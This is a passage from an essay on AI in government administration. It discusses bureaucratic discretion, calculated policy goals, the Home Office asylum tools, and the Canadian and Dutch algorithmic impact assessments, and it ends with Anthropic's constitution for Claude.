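The sociologist Paul du Gay defended human officials on related grounds in *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000), arguing that an official who sets her own enthusiasms aside is acting morally. A caseworker who despises a claimant's politics but pays him exactly what the regulations allow is following an ethic of office, which takes training and self-restraint. Du Gay was answering some critics who had described bureaucrats as people who set aside their morals at work, and management reformers who wanted officials to show more enterprise and enthusiasm.

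Such an official is impersonal on principle. Mökander and Schroeder count impersonality as instrumental, so she has no obvious place in their scheme. Software can copy her impersonality but not her ethic, which may also require her to tell a minister that an order is unlawful.

In *Whigs and Hunters* (1975), the historian E. P. Thompson called the rule of law an "unqualified human good", to the surprise of many fellow Marxists. The book is about the Black Act of 1723, which made dozens of offences punishable by death, many involving poaching or damage to landowners' property. Thompson thought it an atrocious law that served the men who passed it, but he did not conclude that law is only a tool of the powerful. Rulers who wanted the law to make them look legitimate had to obey it themselves at times, and poor people sometimes won in court.

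Thompson was defending limits on power, not efficient enforcement. If flawless software had applied the Black Act, more people would have hanged. His argument therefore supports published criteria and a fair hearing, but not automating a bad law.

### Who gets the cushion?

Mökander and Schroeder accept most of what Sparks and Jayaram say, but answer that discretion and chance have cushioned people against harsh laws.

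The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of this discretion in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Teachers, police officers and welfare workers have too many cases and too little time, and their rules often conflict or don't fit, so they have to decide whom to help and how closely to examine each case. Lipsky argued that these decisions become the policy the public actually gets. Not all of them are merciful, since workers also take shortcuts, make people wait, and favour clients who are likely to succeed.

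In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) defend both AI and some discretion. They cite Mökander and Schroeder for the idea that AI can continue Weber's rationalisation, but regard this as desirable because well-designed systems could make an office easier to inspect. They want clear human responsibility for every decision and staff who can check that the software works.

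Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argued that officials' different moral temperaments correct one another. In the benefits office, one caseworker may be strict about savings, another may spend an hour looking for a lawful way to help, and a third may warn her managers that the limit is making people homeless. If every office used the same software, a single disposition could replace this mixture. Schmitz and Bryson fear that such an administration would also be less able to resist extreme policies. A more capable system would not solve this problem and might make it worse.

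Officials can also discriminate when they decide who receives leniency. In *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), the economists Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello examined speeding tickets in Florida, where the fine jumps once a driver is far enough over the limit. Police officers often reduced the fine by recording a speed just below the jump, but they did this less often for minority drivers than for white ones. Goncalves and Mello estimated that 42% of the officers discriminated.

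Sanford Schram, Joe Soss and colleagues found something similar in welfare offices. For *Deciding to Discipline* (2009), they gave case managers invented cases of clients who had broken a rule, and analysed state records. A previous penalty on a client's file raised the chance of another penalty more for black clients than for white clients.

Discretion can also keep people dependent. Douglas Hay, a historian who worked with Thompson, argued in 1975 that eighteenth-century English landowners gained power from the mercy they could arrange. Many condemned thieves escaped the gallows through a royal pardon, and a respectable man's word helped them get one. The mercy was real, but the poor had to earn it by deference, which made the landowners resemble Pettit's kind master.

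None of this shows that perfect enforcement would be better for the people concerned. The pardoned thieves lived, and if Florida's officers had recorded every speed exactly, many drivers would have paid more. Removing one official's discretion may also give it to another. *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (2014), by M. Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr, found that black defendants in American federal courts received sentences almost 10% longer than those of comparable white defendants. Prosecutors' choice of charges, especially charges with a mandatory minimum sentence, explained most of the gap. Mandatory minimums restrict judges but make the prosecutor's choice matter more.

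The evidence suggests a government should write leniency into the rule where it can foresee the need. If Parliament exempted money set aside for a funeral, the claimant with £6,200 would not need a sympathetic caseworker. Claimants whose cases nobody foresaw could then appeal to a person who must give reasons. This keeps some discretion but makes it easier to see who benefits from it.

### A personal speed limit

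*Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Günther, 2026) examines two ambitions that go well beyond automating settled rules. The first is a law that gives each person a single correct instruction for every situation, and the second is technology that leaves people unable to disobey.

He illustrates the first with the "micro-directive", an idea from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett. Lawmakers would set only a goal, such as safe traffic, and an AI system would turn it into personal instructions. It might tell a driver with twelve years' experience to keep to 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m., and a control unit in her car could enforce the limit. She can still choose to speed over a speed bump and damage her car, but the control unit would give her no choice.

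Günther warns that the state would know almost everything about each driver, who would know only her own instruction. Citizens could not compare their treatment or imagine themselves in each other's place, and he expects solidarity between them to collapse. He also fears that people who never have to interpret a rule, or decide to obey it, will lose the capacity for moral judgement and so find it harder to criticise the law itself. He quotes the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argued in 2008 that perfect enforcement makes it harder for a society to build momentum to change unjust laws.

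The warning about knowledge is the stronger one, and it shows how far micro-directives are from the rules that Sparks and Jayaram defend. A posted speed limit is public and applies to everybody, while a micro-directive results from a calculation that the driver cannot do herself. Anyone who defends rules because they are predictable therefore has a good reason to oppose micro-directives.

The warning about moral judgement is a prediction, which Günther supports with other scholars' arguments rather than evidence that people's judgement has declined. The effect on reform is also uncertain. Mökander and Schroeder expect people to notice that they dislike a law once officials apply it exactly, which might speed up its repeal. How quickly a law changes probably depends largely on whom it hurts. Speed limits might change within a year if every member of parliament were fined for each moment of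 speeding, whereas the parents ruined by the Dutch all-or-nothing rule had to wait much longer for change.

Günther concedes that the question is one of degree. He thinks it would be hard to object to a device that stops a drunk person from starting a car, or to judges who use AI to weigh the circumstances of an accident. He objects to a society in which such devices are so common that nobody needs to be responsible any more.

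### When an end becomes a formula

Mökander and Schroeder concede that policy optimisation has a democratic advantage, because a government must state its goals before a machine can pursue them. According to Boston Review (2024), the political theorist Josh Simons makes a related argument that institutions have to make deliberate choices when they design algorithms. Once people see that these choices are political, in his view, they may ask for a say in other decisions that officials had presented as neutral.

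Watson and colleagues quote the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who argue that any sensible decision rule already contains a numerical weighting, whether or not anyone has written it down. Suppose the benefits office can choose between two ways of checking claims:

| | Wrongful refusals a year | Overpayments a year |
|---|---|---|
| Strict check | 40 | £100,000 |
| Lenient check | 20 | £160,000 |

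An office that chooses the strict check accepts 20 more wrongful refusals to save £60,000, so it acts as if preventing each one were worth no more than £3,000. The managers may never have thought of that figure and might be ashamed of it, so claimants have good reason to want it published.

But writing a goal as a formula can also change the goal. Mökander and Schroeder remark that it is easier to keep good records of how much money people have than of what they do with it. A government that wanted to give its citizens equal opportunities might therefore end up telling the machine to equalise their incomes.

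Something like this happened in American hospitals that used software to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that the health system had been spending less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the software rated black patients as healthier than they were. Watson and colleagues cite simulations in which correcting this nearly tripled the number of black patients who received help. The goal built into the software had shifted from meeting need to predicting cost, although the hospitals still wanted to help the sickest patients.

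The same case also supports the defence of formulas. Because the software had a definite target, the researchers could compare its scores with how ill the patients really were and suggest a better target. This would have been much harder with the unspoken preferences of a thousand nurses.

An explicit end helps the public only if somebody outside the project sees it in time. Amsterdam's team chose its measure of fairness openly and with care, but the elected city council never voted on it. Vague wording can also be useful because it lets a parliament pass a law promising "decent" housing even when its members disagree about what is decent. Somebody has to settle that question to write a formula, and if the members cannot agree, that person may be a programmer. Stating an end openly therefore makes a society more democratic only if its representatives also decide on the formula.

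### Does a shared assumption do any harm?

People can share an institution's belief in calculation and still use calculation to resist it. A trade union that uses a company's accounts to argue for higher wages shares the company's belief in bookkeeping. Similarly, ProPublica's journalists counted errors to attack a program that also relied on counting. Mökander and Schroeder are therefore wrong to infer from the shared assumptions that proposals for fair, transparent and accountable AI risk making the tensions worse.

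The argument also depends on the premise that people who use a method for one purpose will come to rely on it for others. This is sometimes true, as with the corrected bias test that kept Amsterdam's pilot going. But a list of shared assumptions can't show how often it happens.

Severe risks raise a more practical objection. Mökander and Schroeder use "control" both for what engineers do to machines and for what a state does to its citizens. If an AI model might help a novice make a biological weapon, the urgent need is to control the model, and somebody has to measure what it can do before the public gets access. Officials could not undo an epidemic afterwards, as they can forgive an unpaid tax bill. People also disagree less about ends in this case, since almost everyone wants to prevent an epidemic.

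Mökander and Schroeder's rule that control may worsen the harms caused by systems that work as intended applies much better to a state that manages its citizens than to a dangerous tool. If a model gives a terrorist accurate instructions, tighter control is plainly part of the remedy. They could answer that they already recommend audits and guardrails for systems that fail, but this model has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

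This control may still require surveillance. An AI company may have to monitor what its users ask, and firms that make DNA to order may have to check their customers. Once these measures exist, people may extend them to lesser dangers. These problems justify limiting such measures to catastrophic risks and reviewing them, but they are a poor reason to give up measurement.

### The pragmatist defence

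Watson, Mökander and colleagues offer the fullest defence of numbers from within the field. They call their approach "sociotechnical pragmatism" and judge an AI system by its consequences in a particular setting, compared with the available alternatives. They point out that the alternative is usually a bureaucracy with its own procedures rather than a single wise official.

One of their examples is *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), in which Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang studied how American agencies distribute housing vouchers and school funds. Agencies often sort people into categories and give everyone in a category the same priority, which hides differences in need. The savings limit does the same when it treats someone with £6,100 like someone with £60,000. Johnson and Zhang think prediction could sometimes reduce inequality, though they do not claim that algorithms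 are better in general.

This position sounds milder than the claim that responsible-AI research reinforces rationalisation. *In Defense of Sociotechnical Pragmatism* set it out in 2023, before Mökander's article with Schroeder appeared, so Mökander did not retreat to it under criticism. The two positions are hard to reconcile. Watson and colleagues say that transparency and regular procedures contribute to good governance, while Mökander and Schroeder trace transparency to the assumptions behind the problem. Somebody could hold both views by saying that transparency improves a system but cannot settle whether the system should exist. That claim is sensible, but it is much weaker than the one in Mökander and Schroeder's abstract.

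Pragmatism is weak when people object to a practice regardless of its results. Watson and colleagues call opposition to AI "on principle" nonsensical in pragmatist terms, although they accept that people should oppose AI that serves unethical purposes. A claimant who believes that the state should never give her a suspicion score might therefore have to prove that scoring does harm before anyone took her objection seriously. Here pragmatism comes close to the instrumental reasoning that Mökander and Schroeder criticise.

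Pragmatism is also a method of inquiry. In *Pragmatism and Experimental Bioethics*, Rydenfelt (2023) takes up the idea, from the American philosophers Charles Peirce and John Dewey, that people can resolve ethical questions by experiment. Dewey proposed that trying out a policy can confirm or disconfirm it, and Rydenfelt compares this to testing a scientific hypothesis.

Watson and colleagues also favour experiments, but mainly to find the best means to ends that people have chosen by debate. Dewey thought experience could also teach people they had chosen the wrong end. Amsterdam's pilot tested whether the model was accurate and unbiased. A trial in Dewey's spirit would also have asked applicants and caseworkers whether the city should be screening people for suspicion at all, and would have counted their answers as results. The people inside such an experiment should at least be able to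 stop it, because the imaginary tax system is an endless experiment too.

### Asylum seekers and the government's own rules

In Britain, lawyers have used the government's guidance on AI to argue for people with very little power. The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has adopted two generative AI tools to help its staff work faster. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches information about the country she fled. Both produce new text for the official who decides whether she would be in danger if she returned.

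The government's *AI Playbook*, first published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for public bodies that use AI. A campaign group asked lawyers to compare the two tools with these principles, and the result is Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion from 2026. The lawyers had only public information to work with, and found problems with several of the principles:

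| What the Playbook requires | What the lawyers found |
|---|---|
| Staff know the tool's limits and check it properly | The Home Office had not explained what it counted as accurate, and had done only limited tests for bias |
| People keep meaningful control | No clear guidance told officials that they must read all the original material |
| The tool suits the job | Nothing showed that the Home Office had considered a solution without AI |
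| The organisation is open | The Home Office had published no equality or data protection assessment, and did not appear to tell applicants about the tools |

In a pilot, 9% of the summaries of applicants' interviews were inaccurate. Officials could not click from a statement in a summary to the passage it was based on, so mistakes would be hard to catch. The Home Office seems to have asked users of the search tool only whether they felt confident in it, and 5% did not.

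The Playbook is not a statute, but the lawyers argue that courts can take it into account when they apply older principles of public law. These principles require a public body to make reasonable enquiries before it decides, consider the relevant facts, and follow a fair procedure. If the government's own guidance tells departments to test their tools, a department that has not tested them will find it harder to persuade a judge that it acted reasonably. The lawyers also conclude that the Home Office probably acts unlawfully if it does not tell applicants about the tools.

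These are the arguments of lawyers working for a campaign group, and a court might reject them. The Playbook did not stop the Home Office from introducing the tools, but it gives asylum seekers a standard that the government chose for itself, much as Thompson's poachers could sometimes hold their rulers to their own laws. The case also suggests that more measurement does not always serve the stronger side. The 9% figure comes from the Home Office's own evaluation, and the lawyers want more such testing, with a clear account of what counts as an accurate summary.

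They also want applicants to see what the software has written about them. An official who knows that 9% of summaries are wrong does not know which ones, but an applicant who reads that soldiers came to her house in May, when she said March, can correct the summary before anyone decides that she is lying.

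## How could guidance be written without resting on calculation?

Guidance on AI can require officials to give reasons, consult the people affected or consider abandoning a project, rather than to calculate a score. Dutch public bodies have had an assessment of this kind since 2021. It has started useful discussions, but researchers who examined ten completed assessments found only four of high quality. Canada's scored questionnaire is easier to enforce, but a department can use it to lower a system's official impact level without earning any points for consultation.

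### Criteria, motives and evidence

Mökander and Schroeder end their paper by calling for debate about which criteria, motives and evidence are legitimate, but they do not say how guidance could settle this. Somebody drafting guidance would have to make fairly concrete choices to meet that demand.

Suppose the benefits office wants a model that scores claimants by how likely they are to have savings above the £6,000 limit. If a claimant's score is high enough, the office stops her payments until she sends in her bank statements. The criteria are the facts that may count against her. A drafter might allow the model to use the interest her bank reports but not her address, even if using her address would make the model more accurate.

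The office's motive could be to save money or to spare people the debts that follow an overpayment. The motive affects what the office should do after a high score, since an office that wanted to prevent debt would probably phone the claimant before it stopped paying her. On evidence, the drafter has to decide whether investigators' past conclusions are good enough to train a model on, and whether an official must weigh the claimant's explanation against her score.

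The drafter also has to say who settles these questions and what happens if they decide the office should not use the model. The office could use numbers as part of the evidence, such as how often it wrongly stopped a payment, but somebody would still have to justify the decision in words.

Critics of calculation have suggested at least four ways to write such guidance. The sample provisions below for the benefits office are invented.

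### Asking whether the system should exist

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues make the most developed case for starting with this question in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use "predictive optimization" for software, such as COMPAS, that predicts what will happen to individuals and helps decide how to treat them. They examined eight such systems and found that the same objections applied to all of them. For example, an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model could correctly predict who will miss a court date, but the judge still wouldn't know whether jail would work better than a text message. Wang and colleagues argue that redesigning the systems would not easily remove these objections, so the developers should have to prove that a system is justified.

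A fraud model fits their definition awkwardly, because a claimant either already has the savings or does not. Several of the objections still apply, including the difficulty of measuring what officials care about. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) address this difficulty using validity, the social science term for whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. They propose questions that a team should discuss and document before it builds anything. The benefits office might have to explain why "an investigator found something" is a fair stand-in for "the claimant broke the rules".

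A drafter could turn these arguments into a duty:

> Before the office buys or builds software that scores claimants, it must publish the problem it wants to solve and a way of solving it without scores. It may go ahead with the software only if it shows why the method without scores would be worse.

The main weakness is that the office wanting the software also writes the answer. The word "worse" may also bring calculation back, because the obvious way to compare software with caseworkers is to count the mistakes each makes. The comparison can be valuable, since rejecting a system leaves the old process in place, and Amsterdam's caseworkers turned out to be biased too.

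McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, goes much further in *Public policymaking*. He wants governments to adopt "decomputing", which means depending less on large-scale computation, involving affected communities as much as possible, and recognising that calculation cannot replace judgement in policy. He thinks AI finds correlations without causes and devalues what people know about their own situation. He recommends people's councils and popular assemblies instead.

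McQuillan says that listening to the people affected could have prevented both Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal. That is plausible, but using smaller computers would not have prevented Robodebt, whose simple averaging hardly needed large-scale computation. His remedy also leaves open what should happen if an assembly hears the arguments and votes for the software.

### Saying what kind of uncertainty it is

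Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argued in *Keep It Complex* (2010) that experts mislead governments when they squeeze everything they do not know into a single risk figure. He distinguishes situations by whether people know what could happen and whether they know how likely it is. His categories apply to the fraud model roughly as follows, though the examples are not his:

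| Stirling's term | What is missing | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Very little | How often a high score is wrong, after thousands of checks | Calculation |
| Uncertainty | Reliable probabilities | Whether claimants will start keeping cash at home | Scenarios and ranges |
| Ambiguity | Agreement about what the outcomes mean | Whether a needless home visit is a nuisance or a humiliation | Discussion among people who disagree |
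| Ignorance | Knowledge of what could happen at all | An effect that nobody has thought of | Monitoring, and decisions that officials can reverse |

Stirling wants experts to give "plural and conditional" advice, meaning several answers, each with the assumptions behind it. Officials might learn that the model is acceptable if home visits are a minor nuisance and unacceptable if they are humiliating. They would then have to say which view they took, a choice that a rating of "medium risk" would hide.

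Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard, made a related proposal in *Technologies of Humility* (2003). She thinks methods such as cost-benefit analysis give officials too much confidence because these methods ignore whatever lies outside the model. She wants governments to examine how they have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how people learn from experience. The benefits office, for example, might ask why it looks so hard for overpayments and does not search for people who are receiving too little.

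A provision in this spirit might limit the use of scores:

> For each serious harm, the office must state whether it can estimate its probability and whether the people affected agree about how bad it would be. If either answer is no, the office must not give the harm a risk score.

This would address Budish's point that some assessments of risk involve values as well as data. But the office still has to decide whether to use the model, and a careful account of four kinds of ignorance does not settle that. People who want to delay a decision can also use uncertainty as a reason, as tobacco companies did for decades by insisting that the science on smoking was unsettled.

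### Deliberating with the people affected

Deliberative guidance brings together the people a decision will affect and lets them argue before anyone makes it. Fourie's framework for policymakers divides this process into three "spaces". In the coordinative space, participants agree on procedures. In the communicative space, they argue about what is at stake. In the decision space, someone ends the discussion and takes responsibility for the result. Fourie offers the framework as a complement to risk assessment, and focuses on how AI could widen people's freedom as well as on the harm it might do. The separate decision space is useful because participants can compare the decision with what they said and know who is responsible for it.

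Some evidence suggests that members of the public can do this well. In 2019, two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members, spent five days considering whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or better able to explain itself. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported the results in 2021. The jurors generally preferred accuracy when the system was diagnosing strokes or matching kidneys to patients. When it was screening job applicants or dealing with offenders, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy. A general rule favouring either one would not have reflected this difference.

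In practice, organisations seldom give participants that much to decide. Fernando Delgado and colleagues studied published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that most projects consulted people about limited aspects of a system, and few let them shape its purpose. Amsterdam's Participation Council did raise the question of purpose, but it had no power to settle it. A stronger provision would say what happens after a disagreement:

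> A panel of claimants and other residents, chosen by lottery and paid for their time, must recommend whether and how the office may use the software. If the office rejects a recommendation, it must publish its reasons and the elected council must vote on the matter.

A fair discussion, however, depends on who comes. A single parent with two jobs is less likely to spend five days on a jury than a retired official, even if the office pays her. Open meetings may attract mainly organised groups and software suppliers. Drawing names by lot reduces this problem, but people can still decline, and whoever chooses the expert witnesses has a lot of influence over the result.

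### Giving reasons and hearing objections

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt defends what she calls the "incomputable self" in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019). She accepts that computers can model people, but argues that because they can model the same person in many different ways, no single model should be treated as the truth about that person. The claimant with £6,200, for example, could be described as over the limit or as having £200 and a funeral to pay for. Hildebrandt wants organisations that base decisions on machine learning to explore and allow for such alternatives. She calls this "agonistic" machine learning because it lets people contest how a system describes them.

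This proposal opposes the belief that a computation can be final, not computation itself. That belief is close to the stronger of the two possible meanings of Mökander and Schroeder's charge about calculability. The proposal also gives contestability a purpose beyond correcting mistakes, because a claimant may dispute how the office has described her even when every figure is accurate.

*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) proposes a test for anyone who advises a decision-maker, with or without software. The adviser needs a justification that convinces the people concerned, and must actively look for "as many and as diverse counterarguments as possible". The justification always remains provisional. Under this test, a supplier could not defend its model merely by pointing out that nobody had complained. The paper acknowledges that "active search" may seem too vague, and a regulator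 would find it hard to say when a supplier had searched enough.

European law already contains part of this design. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can contest many important decisions that organisations make by purely automated means. In February 2025 the European Union's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer whom a phone company had refused after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used the data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. For the benefits office, a drafter might add a right to answer before any money stops:

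> The office may not stop a payment because of a score alone. It must first tell the claimant which facts counted against her and consider her reply, and the official who considers it must have the power to drop the case.

This design puts most of the burden on the claimant, who must understand the letter, find the documents and argue her case when she may have little money. Robodebt put a similar burden on people. Individual challenges seldom reveal patterns, so the right to object works better if the office also publishes its error rates.

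### A fraud model in Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that supports the federal directive on automated decisions, and departments must use it. The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. A system's risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places it at one of four levels: level I up to 25%, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75%, and level IV above that. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score.

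Suppose a Canadian office plans the same fraud model, and its answers come to 91 points, or 54%, which is level III, "high impact". Without having consulted anybody, the office then claims 60 of the 65 points for safeguards such as audit trails, privacy measures and a way to appeal.

| | Points | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 91 of 169 | 54% (level III) |
| Safeguards | 60 of 65 | 92% |
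| Consultation | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Total for mitigation | 60 of 75 | 80% |
| Score after the 15% deduction | 77 of 169 | 46% (level II) |

The model has fallen from "high" to "moderate" impact. Reading the deduction as 15 percentage points would leave 39%, which is also level II. Any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58% can drop a level in this way.

The lower level matters because the directive requires a person to make the final decision at level III but lets software decide alone at level II. So the office could let the model stop payments automatically. The safeguards may be real, and a good appeal route does reduce harm, but the office would have received no deduction with 59 points and receives the full deduction with 60.

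The tool also handles ignorance badly. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict for the mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on the risk questions, an office that has never examined how its model affects disabled claimants could receive a lower risk score than one that has looked and found a problem. NIST's warning about unmeasured risks applies here.

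Setting the weights requires judgement. In an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool, consultation was worth 2 of the 46 mitigation points, or about 4%. It is now worth 10 of 75, or about 13%. Somebody decided that consultation should count for more, but the office in the example can still reach the threshold without it.

Canada's approach has several advantages. Departments have to publish their final results and update them when the system changes, so journalists and claimants can see what an office said about its own software. The questions cover dignity, autonomy and whether officials can reverse a decision, as well as data and accuracy. Each impact level also carries specific duties, which an office cannot avoid by writing a persuasive justification.

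A low impact level brings few requirements, however. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage work on benefit claims gives the system 30 points, which puts it at level I. That level has no specific requirements for peer review or for notifying clients. This may be reasonable for software that sorts a queue of files. But departments answer the questions about their own projects, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that comparable tools from Dubai and a Ghanaian university also rely on self-assessment.

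No score by itself requires a department to abandon a system. Even a "very high impact" score leads to further safeguards, much as the AI Act allows high-risk systems under conditions. The office has to give its reasons for automation, but no threshold would reflect the objection of claimants who think the state should never score them for suspicion.

### The same model in the Netherlands

Utrecht University developed the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (IAMA), a guided discussion about human rights and algorithms, for the Dutch interior ministry. The second version of the IAMA (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) recommends a group of four to seven people that includes a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. The group meets in person with a chair and writes down its answers and reasons. It discusses why the organisation wants the algorithm, what the algorithm is,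 how staff will use it, and which rights it affects. It then advises on whether to go ahead, and a politician or senior official decides.

The group would begin by naming the problem the fraud model is meant to solve. If the problem is that claimants run up debts, somebody may ask why the office does not simply remind them of the savings limit. The group would later ask what knowledge and skill staff could lose, whether the office might start using the model for something else, and how it would withdraw the model.

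There is some measurement too. The group has to choose metrics and decide what result would be good enough. It also rates the effect on a right as "serious", "medium" or "light", which is a rough score in words. This rating determines how strong the reasons for using the algorithm have to be. For a serious effect, the algorithm must be very effective and there must be no other way to reach the goal, while for a light effect a small improvement may be enough. If the group concludes that using the algorithm would be unreasonable, it must stop and go "back to the drawing board".

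At the end, the group weighs all the interests against each other. Gerards and colleagues write that nobody can do this in a wholly rational way, because it is so hard to compare things as different as cost savings, efficiency, privacy and environmental impact. Such an open admission is rare in official documents on AI, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that guidance on responsible AI always assumes that social life is calculable.

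IAMA also has gaps. The group must state whether the people affected have a say, but it can continue even if they have none. It can also skip the detailed questions on severity, effectiveness and necessity, including whether the office could reach its goal without an algorithm, if existing legislation or case law already settles whether the effect on people's rights is justified. The closing part returns briefly to necessity, but by then the group may be in a hurry to finish.

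| | Canada's assessment | IAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A score and a level with fixed duties | Written reasons and advice |
| What it brings out about the fraud model | How far its recorded risks and safeguards compare with those of other systems | Whether the problem is clear and another solution would do |
| What it can miss | Risks the office has not examined | The views of claimants who are not in the room |
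| What could stop the model | A decision outside the scoring | A decision by the responsible politician or official |
| Publication | Compulsory | Organisations are often reluctant to share it |

The Canadian score is more predictable than the Dutch discussion, and anyone can check its arithmetic, but the discussion is better at revealing when people have not thought about a question. A government could use both, first holding the discussion to decide whether the model should exist and then calculating its level.

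### What Dutch officials did with it

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots of the first version, known in English as FRAIA. Participants who had doubted its value were "always positively surprised afterwards", and many liked hearing how people in other roles had made decisions. They also found the process slow and often did not know when an answer was good enough. Some worried that colleagues would treat it as a box to tick. The organisations had volunteered, and Straatman and Muis worked on the second version, so this is a fairly friendly test.

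Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), from an outside consultancy, then rated 570 answers that officials had written in ten assessments. The assessments came from five public bodies and again used the first version. In four of them, officials had answered most of the questions fully and with reasons. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. More than one team wrote "very open" when asked how open it could be about its algorithm. Others answered a question about the quality of their data by saying who checked it.

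The assessments had the worst gaps in the parts that matter most to a critic of calculation. In three assessments, Blijden and colleagues could not tell what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve. Officials most often failed to complete the test of necessity, mainly because they had not examined alternatives. They tended to describe effects from the organisation's point of view, even when asked about citizens. They did not routinely include the people affected, and some said they did not know how to.

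This is partly because several organisations assessed algorithms that were already in use, which left little room to discuss whether to build them. A lack of expertise explains more, since most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer and only one could afford to hire a specialist. The same organisations filled in their privacy assessments much more consistently, because officials knew that field better and regulators had published detailed guidance on what a good answer looks like.

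The officials in effect wanted more predictability. They kept asking how they could know that they were doing it right, and Blijden and colleagues recommend guidelines and sample answers. These would probably improve the weaker assessments, but they could also encourage teams to copy the samples. People who have to follow open-ended guidance may push it back towards fixed rules even if nobody believes that society is calculable.

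All five organisations said that IAMA had started an ethical discussion that they had previously had much less often or not at all. Blijden and colleagues add that the written answers do not always reflect the quality of the conversation, and that slowness can be a useful part of it. These accounts are encouraging but hard to check. Blijden and colleagues asked whether an assessment had ever led an organisation to drop an algorithm, but their report does not give the answers. The number of organisations that had done so would have been more informative than any of the ratings. The sample is also small and made up of volunteers, and the shorter second version of IAMA came out too late to be included.

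### Council of Europe and British guidance

In November 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted HUDERIA, a methodology for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Users first study the context to decide whether a system needs closer examination, then engage with the people it may affect, assess the possible harms and plan how to address them. They consider how serious a harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether it is reversible and how probable it is.

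HUDERIA therefore keeps probability but adds questions that call for judgement. For the fraud model, an assessor would have to treat a week without money for food differently from a delayed letter, even if delayed letters were far more common. The methodology also encourages assessors to consider how their background affects what they notice. It is voluntary, however, so a government can ignore it or use only the convenient parts.

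British guidance relies on discussion as well. The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) covers seven principles, including fairness, privacy and environmental sustainability, and comes with a self-assessment tool in which teams record their decisions. It states that the principles can conflict. For example, collecting more data about claimants' ethnicity may reveal bias but intrudes on their privacy. The framework advises teams to involve affected communities, consult human rights law and "ensure meaningful and inclusive deliberation". It provides no formula for the trade-off and no rule on who decides if the deliberation ends in disagreement.

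One recommendation is that a team should consider another solution if it cannot explain in plain language how data or AI solves a defined problem. This comes close to raising the question of whether a system should exist. The test is sensible, but an office could easily pass it by saying that the fraud model finds fraud. It would be harder to explain to a claimant why the office suspects her.

According to the UK Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), officials prepared the new edition of the guidance by gathering feedback from more than 100 users across government and working with outside experts and civil society groups. They planned more user testing and a further update in the first half of 2026. Testing with officials can show whether the guidance is clear and practical, but researchers would also have to ask the people those officials assess to learn whether it protects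 anyone.

### Reasons for a machine

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which is guidance for the AI model itself. The document describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Its 2023 constitution was mainly a list of principles. In the new one, Anthropic explains at length why it wants Claude to behave in certain ways, and mostly asks Claude to weigh the considerations in each situation.

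Anthropic says that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder to talk a model out of. But it also says that they cannot anticipate every situation and that following them rigidly can do harm. It fears, too, that training a model to follow a narrow rule may affect how the model sees itself more broadly. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not serve the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself from blame than about people.

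The company has a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties, because it thinks predictability matters more than flexibility where a mistake would be catastrophic. The AI Act similarly combines flat bans with open-ended duties, and this is a reasonable way to divide decisions between rules and judgement.

Claude's constitution shows that even engineers who train a model by mathematical methods can write their guidance as reasons. They still need measurement, because anyone who wants to know whether Claude follows the constitution has to test it on many cases against some standard for a good answer. Relying on judgement also makes the model's answers less predictable for the user. If the benefits office used such a model, two claimants in similar positions might get different answers, both with thoughtful reasons. The usual worries about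 a caseworker's discretion would then apply to software that handles every case in the country.

The constitution is also controlled by a company, Anthropic, which decides what it contains and how much influence the public has on it. In 2023, Anthropic experimented with public input by working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to let about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. A model trained on the public's principles performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less bias on a standard test. The following year, Anthropic added one principle from this work, on respect for disabled people, to Claude's constitution.

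### What judgement costs

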